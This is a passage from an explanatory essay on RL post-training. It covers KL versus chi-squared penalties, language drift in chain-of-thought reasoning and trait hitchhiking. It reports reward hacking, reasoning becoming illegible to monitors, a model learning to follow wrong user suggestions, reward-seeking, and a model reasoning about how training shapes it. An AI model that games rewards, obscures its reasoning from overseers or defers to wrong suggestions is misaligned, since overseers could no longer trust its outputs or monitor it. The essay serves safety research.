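The uniform penalty preserved quality but gave a much lower GenEval score, so that row does not conflict with Liang and colleagues' claim, which is about runs with equal rewards. GARDO matched the unpenalised run's GenEval score with much less damage to quality. A selective penalty can therefore change both how fast the policy learns and which high-scoring images it learns to make.

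He and colleagues also report results on two other quality measures, but these come from the same models used to select which images to penalise, so they are weaker evidence. The diversity score also appears to use the same image features as the diversity factor in training.

GARDO relies on extra reward models for its protection, so their errors limit it. If all the models score the same fault too highly, the uncertainty estimate is low and the fault spreads. If an image is good in a way that only the main reward measures, GARDO treats it as a probable exploit. If an exploit has already spread when GARDO replaces the reference model, it becomes part of the new reference, and the penalty then discourages its removal.

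A strong uniform penalty can suppress a useful ability that is rare in the base model, as it did in a counting test by He and colleagues. They trained models on prompts for one to nine objects and then tested them on prompts for ten. The base model drew the right number 1% of the time. GRPO raised this to 9% with a strong penalty, 27% with a weaker one and 28% with none, while GARDO raised it to 38%.

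### Replacing the logarithm with a chi-squared penalty

Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan argue in *Correlated Proxies* (2025) for penalising the chi-squared divergence instead. For single outputs it is

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y)² / π_ref(y) − 1

Chi-squared divergence grows with the probability ratio, while KL divergence grows with the ratio's logarithm. In the heavy-tailed example, the policy that got enormous scores on 1% of its outputs has a KL divergence of 0.22 but a chi-squared divergence of about 100 million.

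The case for this penalty rests on a guarantee about true reward. Suppose that, on the base model's outputs, the measured reward has a correlation of r > 0 with the true one. In units of standard deviations, the measured reward is then r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error that is uncorrelated with the true reward. When the policy moves away from the base model, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the rise in the average error to the square root of the chi-squared divergence. It follows that

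true gain ≥ [measured gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)] / r

If the correlation r is 0.9, the measured reward rises by one standard deviation and the chi-squared divergence is 1, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.63 standard deviations. Developers can estimate the correlation from ordinary outputs, and the guarantee requires no assumption about how the reward behaves elsewhere. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the chi-squared penalty reduced reward hacking more than a KL penalty in several realistic settings, including language models trained on human feedback. In tasks with several steps, they apply the penalty to how often the policy visits each situation, not just to its choice of actions.

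The same property makes it harder for training to amplify rare but useful solutions. Raising a mode's probability from 0.001 to one half gives a KL divergence of 2.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 249. If the mode starts at one in a billion, the figures are 9.7 and 250 million. On the second prompt of the running example, which only B solves, the best policy under a KL penalty with β = 0.1 uses B 95.7% of the time. Under a chi-squared penalty with the same weight, it uses B 0.6% of the time, and the weight has to fall to 0.001 before B reaches 50%. An equally rare exploit with the same reward would be penalized exactly as much as B, so a developer who suppresses the exploit this way also loses most of the use of B.

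### Why closeness to an imitator is a weak guarantee

The penalties discussed so far measure distance from the base model, on the assumption that its behaviour is acceptable. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell question that assumption in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024). A pretrained language model predicts what people would write. Its predictions include uncertainty about those people, so it gives some probability to behaviour that none of them would choose.

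Cohen and colleagues treat the base model as an ideal Bayesian predictor, which averages many hypotheses ν about how a trusted person behaves, each with a weight w. The average gives any output y a probability of at least w · ν(y). If the policy behaves exactly as ν predicts, then

KL(ν ‖ base model) ≤ log(1/w)

Suppose the base model gives a weight of one in a million to a hypothesis describing someone who pursues a high score by any means. A policy could behave that way throughout with a total KL divergence from the base model of at most 13.8, or about 0.0014 per token over 10,000 tokens. If the trusted person would never act this way, the policy's divergence from that person is infinite. Staying close to a model of a person is therefore a much weaker requirement than staying close to the person.

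The weight of a bad hypothesis falls as evidence against it accumulates, so the problem is worst in situations unlike anything in the training data. Simple behaviour also incurs little KL penalty, because the predictor gives more weight to simpler hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues proved their results for idealised predictors and acknowledge that present systems are too weak to show the failure exactly. They also fine-tuned a language model and found evidence that the concern is plausibly relevant in practice. As a theoretical alternative, they propose a reference that gives each action the lowest probability assigned to it by any plausible hypothesis, and uses the remaining probability to ask for help.

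The bound shows which policies a KL penalty would allow, but not which ones training will find. Training may never sample behaviour with a weight of one in a million, so some of the protection that people attribute to the penalty currently comes from poor exploration and would be lost if exploration improved.

### When reasoning drifts away from human language

Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read this text, or have other models read it, to check what a model is doing. With a verifiable reward for the final answer alone, nothing in the reward requires the working to stay readable. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study how far it can move from human language. They define language drift as the average over prompts of

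KL(human language ‖ model)

where both distributions cover the chain of thought and the answer together. They prove three results:

1. Training that only raises the average reward permits unlimited drift. From any starting model, there are sequences of models whose reward never falls and whose drift exceeds any limit.
2. Supervised fine-tuning on a fixed distribution of written solutions has a finite limit. A model that stopped producing those solutions would fit its training data worse.
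3. Any limit on drift costs some reward. For every limit, a looser one allows a higher maximum reward.

The proofs assume a finite vocabulary and finite text lengths, a reward of 1 or 0 for the final answer, and distributions that give every possible text a nonzero probability. They also define a training run as any sequence of models whose reward never decreases. The first theorem therefore shows what can happen without lowering the reward, but it doesn't show what a policy gradient with a KL penalty would do.

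The third theorem is weaker than it sounds because of how Sullivan and Koller measure drift. Suppose that people answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, whatever working they write, and that a model writes the same working but answers correctly 99.9% of the time. The model's drift is 1.46, because it almost never gives an answer that people often give. At 99.9999% accuracy the drift is 3.53, even though the working is still the same. Limiting drift to 1.46 would satisfy the theorem and lower accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point.

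Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers and that they have not shown how steeply reward falls as the limit tightens. They argue that such cases still matter because, if a model copied human working on problems that people usually get wrong but answered correctly, the working would no longer mean what it appears to mean.

Much drift seems avoidable in principle. All chains of thought that lead to a correct answer earn the same reward, so for any β above zero the target distribution keeps the base model's proportions among them. A strange phrase becomes more likely under the target only if it leads to correct answers more often than ordinary phrases do. Any other drift among correct solutions would have to come from the path of training or from the absence of a penalty.

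Sullivan and Koller trained three small base models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with five random seeds for each method. To measure legibility, they showed three other models the first part of a chain of thought, without the question, and asked them to guess the trained model's answer. The last column compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning at similar accuracy, and a negative number means the reinforcement learning text was harder to follow.

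| Base model | Accuracy before training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning | Difference in legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.28 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.01 |

Qwen could already solve most of the problems but often kept writing after its answer, so it had little to learn beyond stopping. Its text stayed as legible as it was after supervised training. The other two models had to improve more, and their text became harder to follow. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift is a side effect of discovering new behaviour.

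However, these experiments do not establish discovery as the earlier sections define it. A base model that answers 8% of problems correctly in one attempt would probably solve many more within a few hundred attempts, but nobody gave Llama or Gemma that many. The evidence links drift to a weak starting point, but with only three models, some other difference between Qwen and the other two could explain the link. The legibility test also gives a lower score to text that merely reaches its answer later.

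In a second test, Llama models trained by reinforcement learning with different random seeds were worse at following each other's reasoning than models trained on written solutions were, and the same was true of Gemma. The runs had apparently drifted in different directions, so a model trained on the same tasks may not be a good choice for monitoring another model's reasoning. Text that a developer can't follow isn't necessarily noise, and may still contribute to a model's performance. Sullivan and Koller cite Jose (2025), who found that removing the illegible parts of frontier models' reasoning made their performance considerably worse.

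None of this shows how much reward developers would lose by keeping reasoning readable. Sullivan and Koller have not tested their third theorem, and their models were far smaller than the ones whose reasoning people most want to monitor.

### Traits that spread along with reward

Training can also make a trait common that the reward never mentions. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let s(y) measure how much of a trait an output has, and let ω(y) be the output's probability after an update divided by its probability before. If the measure itself stays fixed, the average level of the trait changes by

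Cov(ω, s)

the covariance of the two over the outputs of the model before the update. Suppose 10% of answers are correct, and a confident tone appears in 60% of correct answers but only 20% of wrong ones. The overall level is 24%. If an update doubles the share of correct answers without changing the tone within either group, the level rises to 28%. If training continues until every answer is correct, it reaches 60%, although no reward ever depended on tone.

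Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a user's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When at least half of the suggestions in training were correct, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. With four options, a suggestion that is right half the time is better than a random guess, so following it earned reward for a model that was poor at arithmetic. The equation closely tracked the change in the model's behavior.

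The equation also explains why rare traits are hard to select. If no output has the trait, s is zero for every output, so the covariance is zero too. Soubki and colleagues propose this process as one way training on a narrow task could cause broader misbehaviour, but their experiments do not test that.

The covariance gives the size of a change but doesn't identify which part of training caused it. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, addresses this with a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it across different training set-ups and models. They aim to find the pressures that favour misaligned traits so that developers can remove the cause instead of correcting the behaviour afterwards.

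One concerning trait is reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will score well instead of about the task itself. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model in which this reasoning can come to dominate even if it starts very rare, provided the training tasks are diverse enough. The diversity required is roughly a straight line against the starting probability on log-log axes, so each tenfold fall in that probability requires multiplying the diversity by about the same factor. A plausible reason is that a general habit like reward-seeking can earn reward on every task, while a specialised one earns it on only a few.

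Evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a test that teaches a model what its grader and another authority each prefer, then measures whose preferences it follows at different stages of reinforcement learning. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, which has published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect that Apollo Research and OpenAI had reported.

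A model might also avoid exploring behaviour that it does not want training to reinforce. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) found that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, without prompting, about how its actions during training could affect its later behaviour.

### How far better checkers help

A reliable checker greatly reduces the risk of rewarding errors, but the rate at which it accepts invalid attempts must be low compared with the rate of real discoveries. Suppose that one in 1,000 unusual attempts contains a valid new method. If the checker wrongly accepts one in 200 of the others, only 17% of the attempts that pass are valid. If it wrongly accepts only one in 100,000, 99% of them are valid. The proof checker Lean leaves little to exploit besides mistakes in the theorem statement, while a checker that compares only final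 numbers is easier to exploit.

An automatic reward can also be accurate but incomplete. Liang and colleagues found that hacking was typically more severe with automatic tests of images than with learned preferences. GenEval may score the objects correctly, but it does not score the background, so the policy can leave the background out without lowering its reward. Similarly, even a perfect check of the answer does not prevent unreadable reasoning, because it does not evaluate the reasoning.

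Staying near the base model preserves its faults along with its strengths. Suppose 20% of the base model's correct answers use invalid reasoning that the checker does not detect. These answers earn the same reward as the sound ones, so they remain 20% of the correct answers in the target distribution for any choice of β. To reduce that share, a developer has to check the reasoning as well or start from a better base model.
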